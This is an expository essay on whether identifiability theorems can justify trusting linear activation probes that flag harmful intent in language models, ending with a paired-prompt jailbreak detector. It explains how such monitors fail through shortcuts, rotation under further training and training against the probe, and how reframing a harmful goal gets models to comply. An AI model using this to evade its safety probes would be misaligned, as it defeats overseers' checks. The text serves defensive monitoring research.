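# Can identifiability theorems justify trusting a probe for harmful intent?

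## Probes, harmful intent and identifiability

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to score that text for some property. Developers use probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks and other harmful projects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that Google DeepMind drew on when it deployed such probes in its Gemini models. The main attraction of probes is that they add almost nothing to the cost of running the language model, which computes its internal numbers anyway. Having a second language model of similar ability check every conversation could double that cost.

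A probe for harmful intent may detect harmfulness, or it may detect something that happened to accompany harmfulness in the training examples, and a good test score does not always show which. Some researchers hope that identifiability theorems can help. These theorems state conditions under which a learned representation provably recovers the hidden factors behind the data. If one of them applied to prompts, a developer might be able to prove that the probe responds to harmfulness.

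### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. A probe for whole prompts usually needs one vector per prompt. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the last token's activation in the last layer, while *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations of the last eight tokens at a layer that did well on the training prompts.

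To train a probe, one collects prompts, labels each of them harmful or harmless, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and records the activation $x$ for each prompt. A linear probe has one weight for every entry of $x$, plus an offset $b$:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the total penalty small, where the penalty is $-\log p$ for a harmful prompt and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score is the distance from a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$, multiplied by the length of $w$. As Tsatsos points out, moving $x$ at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged, so a linear probe measures only one direction out of several thousand.

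An even simpler way to get $w$ is to subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tried this and a more refined fit on twelve small models, with only 100 examples per class, and both methods worked well by the usual measure.

That measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no company would use, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in practice, where a developer has to pick one threshold. The second measure, recall at 1% false positives, is the share of harmful cases the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag one harmless case in a hundred. Llorente-Saguer's refined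 fit averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 0.797. On the same prompts, ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 0.939 but a recall of only 0.304, meaning it missed about 70% of the harmful prompts at that threshold.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be far too high. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million requests, a probe with 80% recall catches 80 of the 100 attacks but also flags about 10,000 innocent requests. This is why Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they choose a threshold.

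None of these figures shows what the language model does with the information. A probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can extract it from the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two precautions. One is to assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels, to see how well it can do by memorising vocabulary. The other is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers often make claims about probes before such checks support them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

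### Three things called harmful intent

In this literature, "harmful intent" refers to at least three different things, and a probe could succeed on one and fail on the others.

A prompt's goal is what it asks for, whatever the wording. Its framing is the role-play, stated reason, tone and setting around the request. "How do I pick this lock?" and a request for a film scene in which a burglar explains lockpicking step by step may have the same goal in different framings. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent" as a synonym for the goal.

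The sender's purpose is what the person means to do with the answer. A locksmith and a burglar can type the same sentence, and *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) notes that the text alone is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers who study purpose therefore have to supply it themselves. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs each query with a harmless and a malicious back-story. For a question about making fire without matches, the harmless back-story is that a camper wants to learn survival skills. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task fixed and writes benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the prompt. But a purpose written into the prompt is a stated reason, which makes it part of the framing, and it can be false, as when a burglar claims to be a locksmith.

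The model's own aim is a separate matter. Some probes target the model's conduct rather than the user's request, such as whether its answer is deceptive or whether a model that researchers have deliberately sabotaged is about to misbehave. A model can represent a request as harmful without having any harmful aim, and it can still comply with that request. Llorente-Saguer tested models after other people had removed their ability to refuse, and the probes detected harmful requests about as well as before, with AUROC within 0.003 of that for the original models.

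Common training labels come closest to the goal. Wang and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer label each prompt by its source dataset, so anything from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, counts as harmful, and anything from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, counts as harmless. Tsatsos trains on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming vocabulary. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. XSTest's labels record which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label short prompts as attacks or as harmless questions that resemble attacks. In all these cases, the label reflects somebody's judgement of what a text requests, and nobody checked what the sender went on to do.

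Labelling prompts by dataset has a further weakness, because two datasets differ in many ways besides harm. AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts mostly do not. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only the final punctuation mark separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99, and stripped the punctuation before fitting any probe. The full stop is a shortcut, meaning a feature that tracks the label in the training data but is not the property the label is meant to record. Other shortcuts may be harder to spot and remove than this one.

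### Identifiability, and why it fails by default

Probes can rely on shortcuts, which is the practical reason to want a guarantee. The relevant theory assumes that unobserved variables, called latent factors, produced the data through a mixing function. The latent factors are identifiable if the data determine them up to a stated class of transformations.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal version for the parameters $\theta$ of a model that assigns a probability distribution $P_\theta$ to the data. The model is identifiable if

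$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

so that two different settings never produce the same distribution. Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a billion tosses cannot distinguish $\mu=1, \sigma=1$ from $\mu=2, \sigma=2$.

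The strict definition often requires more than anyone needs. A method that recovers a factor in different units, for instance, loses little. Theorists therefore prove identifiability "up to" a class of permitted changes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that a smaller class generally requires stronger assumptions.

For representations, the basic failure already appears with two factors. Let $z_1$ be how harmful a prompt's goal is and $z_2$ how theatrical its framing is, and suppose that the two are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is

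$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by any angle $\theta$:

$$u_1 = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta, \qquad u_2 = -z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta$$

Rotation preserves distance, so $u_1^2+u_2^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$, and it also preserves area. The pair $(u_1,u_2)$ therefore has the same density as $(z_1,z_2)$, that of two independent standard Gaussians. Suppose the observed data are $x = m(z_1, z_2)$ for some mixing function $m$. Someone could instead claim that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the true factors, and that the true mixing function rotates them back and then applies $m$. Both accounts imply the same distribution of $x$, so no amount of data on $x$ can distinguish them.

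The choice matters for a detector. At 45 degrees, $u_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so a very harmful request in an average framing ($z_1=2, z_2=0$) and a request of average harmfulness in a very theatrical framing ($z_1=0, z_2=2$) both score 1.41 on $u_1$.

Non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity when the mixing function is linear, but not when it is general. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that an unrestricted mixing function always allows infinitely many solutions, and showed how to construct whole families of them. When the data points are independent draws from one distribution, assuming that the factors are independent is too weak to single out the true ones, whatever their distributions.

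Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor with every other without changing their joint distribution. A method that uses only the observations therefore cannot distinguish separated factors from fully mixed ones unless its designer adds assumptions about both the model and the data.

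These results concern learning without labels, whereas a probe is trained with them. If the labels depended on $z_1$ alone, and framing varied independently of them, enough labelled data would identify $z_1$. But if most of the harmful training prompts are also theatrical, a blend such as $u_1$ may separate the classes nearly as well, and the training score gives little reason to prefer one direction over the other. Llorente-Saguer found something similar in real models, after summarising activations from the same layer in two ways, by taking the largest value of each entry across the prompt and by taking the last token, and fitting a harm direction to each. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each reached an AUROC above 0.9 on the other's activations, so good separation did not identify a single "harmfulness direction".

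### The argument, and what "trust" would mean

Theorists have escaped the impossibility results by bringing in extra information, and one convenient kind is pairs of examples that share a factor. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a theorem of this kind with pairs of images in mind. Farzam and colleagues bring pairs to prompts, with guarantees of their own, to train a jailbreak detector (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). Put the two together and an attractive argument suggests itself:

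1. Every prompt arises from two latent factors, a goal and a framing.
2. We can construct pairs of prompts that hold one factor fixed while the other changes.
3. By an identifiability theorem, an encoder (a network that maps activations to a new representation) trained on such pairs recovers the goal, all of it and nothing else, up to an invertible function.
4. Therefore we can trust a probe on that encoder's output to detect harmful goals.

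This route is appealing because it makes the assumptions explicit. Joshi and colleagues argue that probes and similar tools fail when conditions change, and that identifiability at least specifies which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it doesn't hold. They also ask whether the assumptions still hold in deployment, which Step 3 does not address. A theorem of this form applies only when its conditions are met, so someone has to show that real prompts and activations meet them.

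Steps 3 and 4 also don't quite match. For binary classification, Joshi and colleagues list recovery up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) as the minimum, because such a map keeps classes separable by a flat boundary. Recovery up to an invertible function is a weaker guarantee, because an invertible function can bend the space so that no flat boundary separates harmful goals from harmless ones. The information is still there, though, and a nonlinear probe could in principle use it.

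The larger problem is the word "trust" in step 4, which bundles together three claims:

- The probe reads the intended factor: its score follows the goal, and does not move when only the framing changes.
- The probe keeps working on new inputs, including prompts unlike its training data.
- The probe keeps its meaning when developers train the model on it, for instance by rewarding the model for activations that the probe scores as harmless.

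A probe that relies on a shortcut keeps working as long as the shortcut correlates with harm, so success on new inputs does not prove that the probe reads the goal. A probe might also read the goal correctly on every kind of prompt in its training data but fail on a kind that was missing from it.

The argument supports the third claim least, because the theorem assumes one fixed mixing function and training changes how the model turns prompts into activations. Training can do this even when it doesn't reward the model for a low probe score, as in the following two studies. Tsatsos applied probes unchanged to further-trained versions of four models. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest barely changed. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base version of Gemma-3, a small Google model, and applied it to the version trained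 to follow instructions. Recall at 1% false positives was 0.175, compared with 0.751 for a newly fitted direction.

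## The theorem that separates content from style

The theorem behind step 3 comes from computer vision. Engineers often train an image encoder without labels by making two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and training the encoder to give both copies similar representations. Encoders trained this way are good at recognising objects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this training keeps what the two copies share and discards what differs between them.

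### How the pairs arise

The theory divides a vector of latent factors $z=(c,s)$ into a content block $c$ with $n_c$ entries and a style block $s$ with $n_s$ entries. A mixing function $f$ turns them into an observation $x=f(c,s)$. For a prompt, $c$ would be the goal, $s$ would be features of the framing such as theatricality and politeness, and $x$ would be the activation.

The second member of a pair arises in four steps:

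1. Keep the content, so that $\tilde c=c$.
2. Pick a random subset $A$ of the style variables.
3. Draw new values for the variables in $A$, from a distribution that may depend on their old values, and leave the other style variables alone.
4. Apply the same mixing function to get $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$.

One pair might differ only in politeness, and another in politeness and theatricality together.

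The theorem allows style to depend on content, as it would if people who want malware used role-play more often than people who want recipes. Much earlier work on recovering latent factors assumed independence, so this helps anyone who hopes to apply the theorem to prompts.

Under these definitions, though, content is whatever the two prompts in every pair share, whether or not the developer had it in mind. If both prompts in every pair are in the same language, language is part of the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point this out and warn that it matters especially in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

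### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs all of these conditions:

- **Exactly shared content.** $\tilde c=c$ with probability one. Approximate agreement is not enough. Whether rewritten prompts share a goal this exactly is an empirical matter.
- **A smooth, invertible mixing function.** Two different settings of $(c,s)$ never produce the same $x$, and both $f$ and its inverse are smooth.
- **Coverage.** The density $p(c,s)$ is smooth, and positive almost everywhere on the space of all combinations of content and style. A combination may be rare, but it has to be possible.
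- **Every style variable can change.** For each style variable $s_l$, step 2 has a positive chance of picking some subset $A$ that contains it. The new values must also have positive density throughout some small region around the old ones, which rules out two style variables in $A$ that always move in lockstep.
- **Continuous factors.** Every latent factor is a real number that varies continuously, and the space of possible values is in one piece, without holes.
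- **Known content size.** The developer knows $n_c$ and gives the encoder's content output exactly that many entries.
- **Infinite data and perfect training.** The encoder reaches the global minimum of a loss averaged over the true distribution of pairs.

von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may fail in practice. Cropping a photograph, for instance, tends to change several factors in a correlated way, which may violate the condition on style changes.

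### What it recovers

The conclusion is block-identifiability. An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content if its output satisfies

$$\hat c = g(x) = h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. Suppose that $c$ is a single number that can be positive or negative. An encoder that outputs $c^3$ qualifies, because one can take the cube root to get $c$ back. An encoder that outputs $c^2$ loses the sign, so it doesn't keep all of the content, and one that outputs $c+0.1s$ keeps something besides the content.

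The theorem has three versions. In Theorem 4.2, the developer fits a complete model of how the pairs arise. If the model's distribution of pairs exactly matches the real one, running the model backwards recovers the content. Fitting such a model is hard for complex data like images.

Theorem 4.3 needs only an encoder, but it has to be invertible. It also has $n$ outputs rather than $n_c$, and training makes the first $n_c$ of them agree within each pair by minimising

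$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)_{1:n_c}-g(\tilde x)_{1:n_c}\rVert^2.$$

Without the invertibility requirement, an encoder could score perfectly by giving the same output for every input. But this requirement severely restricts the network's design.

Theorem 4.4 replaces that requirement with a second term in the loss. The encoder now outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

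Here $H$ is differential entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. A constant output has entropy $-\infty$, so it's now the worst solution. The uniform distribution has entropy 0, the highest of any distribution on the unit cube, so the loss can't go below 0.

This loss is close to one that engineers already use. The contrastive loss InfoNCE compares each example with its own partner and with the partners of other examples in a batch of $K$ pairs. Write $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ for the similarity between the encoder's outputs for $x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$, and $\tau$ for a positive constant. The loss for example $i$ is

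$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\mathrm{sim}_{ij}/\tau}} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}_{ii}}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j} e^{\mathrm{sim}_{ij}/\tau}.$$

The first term on the right falls as the two members of a pair move closer together. The second falls as different examples move apart. It corresponds to the entropy term in Theorem 4.4 only in the limit as $K$ goes to infinity, and real batches are finite.

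### Why style drops out

The proof looks at $h=g\circ f$, the function from latent factors to the encoder's output.

The first step is to show that this output is the same for both members of a pair. Both terms of the loss are at least zero, so if some encoder reaches zero, every perfect encoder must make each term zero. One can build such an encoder by undoing $f$, keeping only $c$, and replacing each entry of $c$ by its percentile given the entries before it. The two members of a pair have the same $c$, so their outputs agree, and the percentiles are uniform. It follows that for any encoder at the minimum,

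$$h(c,s)=h(c,\tilde s)$$

with probability one.

In the second step, suppose for contradiction that $h$ depends on some style variable $s_l$. Then some entry of $h$ has a nonzero derivative with respect to $s_l$ at some point. Because $h$ is smooth, that entry strictly increases or decreases as $s_l$ moves through a small interval around the point. So $h$ would give different outputs for a pair that differs only in this variable, with $s_l$ just above the point and $\tilde s_l$ just below it. By continuity, the same would be true of all pairs sufficiently close to that one. The conditions on coverage and style changes ensure that such pairs occur with positive probability, which contradicts the first step. So $h$ depends on $c$ alone. For the encoder that outputs $c+0.1s$, a pair with $s=1$ and $\tilde s=-1$ gives outputs 0.2 apart.

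It remains to show that $h$ keeps all of the content. For Theorem 4.4, von Kügelgen and colleagues take this from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which has a proposition that a differentiable map between suitable spaces is one-to-one whenever it turns one positive, finite density into another. That is right for a single content variable, but with two or more the proposition needs a further condition. A counterexample is the function

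$$F(w)=\int_0^w e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

of a complex number $w$, viewed as a map from the plane to itself. Its derivative is never zero and it reaches every point of the plane, yet it takes some values more than once. If $w$ has a density proportional to $|F'(w)|^2e^{-|w|^4}$, then $F(w)$ has a positive, finite density everywhere. As it stands, then, the proof of Theorem 4.4 shows that a perfect encoder carries only content, but not that it carries all of it. Theorem 4.3 avoids the problem by requiring an invertible encoder. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce anything as contrived as $F$, and the simulations below recovered nearly all of the content, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a practical worry.

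### The simulations and the image tests

von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, all Gaussian, which a small random neural network mixed together. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and then tried to predict the true factors from its output. The score is $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that the prediction accounts for.

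| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence among the factors | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | The same, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A method that discards style can still produce the 0.80 in the last row if style depends on content, because content then partly predicts style. Suppose that $s=c+\text{noise}$, where $c$ has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1. Then a perfect copy of $c$, with no other information about style, predicts $s$ with an $R^2$ of $4/5=0.80$.

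The 0.37 in the third row is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The content and style blocks are independent there, so content can't predict style, and the encoder's output must contain some style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that because the content variables were correlated, three outputs were nearly enough to hold all five, and the encoder used the spare capacity for style. The theorem rules this out at the global minimum, so the leakage comes from finite training. They saw similar leakage when the encoder had more outputs than there were content variables. With too few outputs, it learned a mixture of the content variables.

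Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, used a check that helps to tell the two cases apart. They compared how well the true content and the learned representation each predicted the style variables. In their simulation with dependent factors, the true content alone predicted the four style variables with $R^2$ between 0.32 and 0.71, and the learned representation gave very similar values, as one would expect if the encoder had kept only content. The check requires the true factors, which nobody has for real prompts.

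The image tests used Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated pictures in which the object's position, rotation, colour and lighting are all known. There are seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. Cropping or recolouring a picture doesn't change the kind of object it shows, so the kind of object should count as content.

When von Kügelgen and colleagues made pairs with colour distortion alone, a linear classifier on the encoder's output identified the object 42% of the time. With small crops alone, accuracy was 14%, about chance for seven classes. With both, it was 100%.

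Two crops of one picture usually share a background colour, which gave the encoder trained on small crops a shortcut. It recovered the background colour perfectly ($R^2$ of 1.00) but learned nothing useful about the object. Colour distortion removed this shortcut. Even the successful combination did not isolate the object's class, since the position of the spotlight, which is independent of the class, was still predictable with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

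The researchers also made pairs by choosing new values for some latent factors and finding the existing image that matched them most closely. With those pairs, the classifier identified the object every time. The problem was editing the finished image, which changes the factors in ways that are hard to control. Developers who rewrite prompts have the same problem, since they can edit the text but not the latent factors.

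### Variants of the theorem

Later and parallel work has changed most of the assumptions, usually by relaxing one at the price of another.

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, let the two members of a pair come from different mixing functions, as a photograph and a sound recording would, but they assume that the shared factors are independent of the private ones, which are specific to each member. For prompts, this would mean that the goal carries no information about the framing. With this assumption, they can recover the private factors too. They also give a rare result for finite data, a bound on how strongly the learned content still responds to the private factors. With $N$ pairs, the part of the bound due to limited data shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$ for standard networks, so halving it takes eight times as many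 pairs. Another part depends on how well the chosen type of network can undo the mixing, and more data doesn't reduce it.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) also allows separate mixing functions, but lets style depend on content. Only the factors specific to one kind of data, such as a caption's phrasing, must be independent of the rest. Yao and colleagues extend the theory to any number of views, each of which may reflect only some of the factors. One of their theorems removes the need to know the content size by maximising the number of factors the views share. They note that this optimisation is difficult and that in practice one would try several sizes.

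Three papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) handles many kinds of data with a loss whose computation grows in proportion to their number. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) works with groups of data whose styles follow different distributions, and replaces statistical independence with a condition on the derivatives of the mixing function. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) uses the design of the alterations to identify content factors one by one, rather than as a block.

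| Result | Where the observations come from | Relation between the factors | Further features |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Pairs, one mixing function | Style may depend on content | Content size known |
| Lyu and colleagues | Pairs, two mixing functions | Shared and private factors independent | Sizes known; private factors also recovered |
| Daunhawer and colleagues | Pairs, two mixing functions | Style may depend on content; data-specific factors independent | Content size known |
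| Yao and colleagues | Any number of views, each showing some of the factors | Any dependence that leaves all combinations possible | One version needs no content size |
| *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* | Groups with different style distributions | Condition on derivatives instead of independence | Styles must differ enough between groups |

The first four results all assume continuous factors, but many of the goals behind prompts look more like categories than points on a scale. Daunhawer et al. and Yao et al. address discrete factors only through experiments.

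Daunhawer and colleagues ran simulations in which either the content or the style was discrete. When style was discrete, the encoder recovered the continuous content almost perfectly. When content was discrete, it captured the content but also a good deal of style, especially when there were few content classes. The loss in Theorem 4.4 explains why. If content can take only ten values, an encoder that depends on content alone has at most ten possible outputs, so its differential entropy is $-\infty$. It can always lower the loss by spreading those outputs out a little, which it can do only by encoding style. For a content variable with two values, harmful and harmless, the loss in its exact form therefore favours an encoder that violates the theorem's conclusion.

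The same thing may have happened in their test on pictures with captions. The captions used five kinds of phrasing unrelated to the picture, so the encoder should have discarded the phrasing. A classifier could still recover it from the encoder's output with 48–80% accuracy, depending on the number of outputs, compared with 20% for guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to discrete factors. A representation of prompts that is meant to ignore wording might have the same problem.

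### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No real dataset meets these conditions exactly, so it matters whether a small violation causes only a small error. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) showed in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that some identifiability theorems fail under arbitrarily small violations of their conditions.

Buchholz and Schölkopf's example involves theorems that assume a piecewise linear mixing function, meaning one assembled from flat pieces. With Gaussian factors, that assumption is enough to identify the factors up to a linear map. But with enough pieces, such a function can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including a twist that rotates each point of the plane by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This twist leaves the distribution of two independent standard Gaussians unchanged. Data from a piecewise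 linear approximation of the twist therefore have almost the same distribution as data with no twist, even though the theorem implies that the two are distinguishable. When Buchholz and Schölkopf started a neural network at the correct twisted solution, training moved it to a simple rotation of the data.

They also proved a positive result for mixing functions that nearly preserve distances locally. Let $\Theta$ measure how far the mixing function $f$ is from preserving them exactly. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and some further conditions hold, one can construct estimates whose average correlation with the true factors is at least $1-C\Theta^2$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $f$. A small violation therefore lowers the guaranteed correlation only slightly, but when $\Theta$ is large, the bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing. The result also requires the factors'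 possible values to form one connected region, and it involves an optimisation problem that is hard to solve in practice.

This theorem is about independent factors, so it doesn't cover content and style. The weakness that Buchholz and Schölkopf found may not carry over either, because the content-style theorem allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and relies on the pairs to identify content. The corresponding worry is that the content may differ slightly between the two members of a pair. Strictly speaking, they would then share no content, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorems include no error bound for that case.

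Yao and colleagues ran into this problem with Causal3DIdent. They made views by the same matching procedure, and because the set of pictures was finite, factors that should have stayed fixed shifted slightly. When only positions were supposed to change, the object's colour should have counted as content, but the encoder's output predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.32. They believe the imperfect matches partly explain the low score. The output still perfectly predicted the kind of object, which the matches preserved.

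A few works study imperfect conditions more directly. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) examines captions that omit or misdescribe parts of a picture, as well as the effect of choosing the wrong content size. With five outputs for three true factors, the extra outputs tended to encode noise. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) proves that, in its own setting, recovery remains exact if the violation is below a threshold, and bounds the error beyond it. Nobody appears to have computed a comparable threshold for prompts, which would require a way to measure how far a pair of prompts is from sharing a goal.

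Training the encoder several times and checking that the results agree is not enough to test the assumptions. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) explains why. Statistical identifiability means that the data and the training method determine the representation, up to permitted changes. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors that produced the data, which requires the assumed process to be the true one. Encoders trained on small crops, for example, could all agree perfectly about the background colour even if the assumed process is wrong.

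### From recovered content to a working classifier

Even if every assumption holds, a linear probe on the encoder's output $h(c)$ could still fail, because $h$ can bend the space.

Suppose an encoder has two outputs, spread uniformly over a square, with harmful goals on the right half and harmless ones on the left. A vertical line separates them perfectly. Now suppose we twist a disc inside the square, rotating each point about the disc's centre by an angle that varies smoothly with its distance from the centre and falls to zero at the edge. The boundary between harmful and harmless goals becomes a spiral inside the disc. If the twist has many turns, no straight line does much better than guessing for the goals there. But the twisted encoder has exactly the same loss as the original, because the two members of each pair still get the same output and the twist preserves area, which keeps the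 outputs uniform. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect one encoder rather than the other.

With a single content variable, this can't happen. An invertible smooth function of one number either always rises or always falls, and the entropy term makes the output uniformly distributed, so the output must be the percentile of $c$ or its reverse. The output therefore preserves the ranking by $c$, but the developer still has to find out whether the order is reversed. A prompt's goal probably takes more than one number to describe, so this result is unlikely to apply to it.

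Trained encoders seem to bend the space much less than the theorem permits. When von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted content with a linear method, they still got $R^2$ between 0.97 and 1.00 in all four simulations. This result is encouraging for linear probes, but it was measured on ten Gaussian variables and doesn't follow from the theorem. Stronger assumptions can guarantee linear recovery. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes such a result from Zimmermann and colleagues: if the factors are uniform on a sphere and the second view follows a specific bell-shaped distribution around the first, contrastive training recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. It would be hard to argue that goals and framings follow those distributions.

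The theorem implies that a probe on the encoder's output gives the same score to both members of every pair, since both have the same $h(c)$. Changing the framing in the ways that the pairs cover therefore can't change the score. The theorem also implies that the best possible classifier on the encoder's output is exactly as good as the best possible classifier on the content itself, because $h$ is invertible. Neither conclusion applies to an ordinary probe on a language model's raw activations, which contain style as well as content.

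The accuracy of that best classifier depends on the labels, which the theorem never uses. Even if the encoder represents every goal faithfully, a developer still needs examples to identify which goals are harmful. If the labels record the sender's purpose, even a perfect representation of the goal may not be enough. Suppose that 30% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and that this share is the same for every framing. A classifier that uses only the goal must treat all these senders alike, so it will be wrong about at least 30% of them. A threshold that flags one harmless request in a hundred also depends on the distribution of scores for harmless requests, which the developer can learn only by scoring a sample of real traffic.

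## A jailbreak detector trained on paired prompts

Farzam and colleagues designed their detector to catch jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal and change only its framing, such as a request for malware presented as an authorised security test. These prompts are fluent and plausible, so a filter that checks for gibberish or known attack strings misses them. The researchers built a collection of paired prompts called GoalFrameBench, a small network called ReDAct that splits an activation into a goal part and a framing part, and a detector called FrameShield that uses the framing part.

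They describe these jailbreaks with a model borrowed from research on human choice, where people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In this account, the goal $G$ fixes a list of net payoffs $q(G)$, one for each consideration, and the framing $F$ fixes the weights $\omega(F)$ on them. The language model complies when

$$\omega(F)\cdot q(G) > U$$

for some threshold $U$. Suppose that the considerations are usefulness and safety, that a harmful request has payoffs of 1 and −2, and that $U=0$. With both weights at 1 the total is −1, and the model refuses. If a fictional setting cuts the weight on safety to 0.3, the total rises to 0.4 and the model complies. A harmless request with payoffs of 1 and 0 gets through in either framing. In this account the harm comes entirely from the goal, which matters later, because FrameShield reads the framing.

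### GoalFrameBench

The harmful starting prompts came from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The harmless ones came from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. For each starting prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten versions with the same goal in new framings, and up to ten with new goals in the same framing. For example, the goal of cheating in online exams appears both as advice for a film script and as research for a cyberpunk story. The framing of a close friend turning to a trusted adviser appears with the goals of bribing a university official and writing malware that disables antivirus software.

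This produced 5,286 prompts, including the starting ones. Farzam and colleagues then added 983 bare statements of goals, which they treat as having no framing, for a total of 6,269. From these they formed 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing. They have not released the collection. It is smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because each prompt appears in about 28 goal pairs on average.

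### ReDAct and its losses

ReDAct takes an activation $\Phi$ from one layer of a language model whose weights stay fixed. One small network, the goal head, turns $\Phi$ into a vector $v_A$, and another, the framing head, turns it into $v_B$. A third network tries to rebuild $\Phi$ from the two vectors. Training minimises a weighted sum of a contrastive loss $C$, an orthogonality loss $O$ and a reconstruction loss $R$:

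$$\mathcal{L}=C+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\,O+\lambda_{\text{recon}}\,R.$$

The contrastive term applies InfoNCE to each head. For the goal head, it increases the inner product between the $v_A$ vectors of two prompts with the same goal, relative to prompts with other goals. It does the same for the framing head, using framing pairs. The orthogonality term is the average of $(v_A\cdot v_B)^2$, which Farzam and colleagues call leakage. The reconstruction term is the squared error in reconstructing $\Phi$, and it stops the heads from discarding information.

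They set $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_{\text{recon}}$ to 1. They also added an adversarial classifier and used gradient reversal, which trains the heads to make the classifier's predictions worse. This is meant to remove information about the wrong factor from each head.

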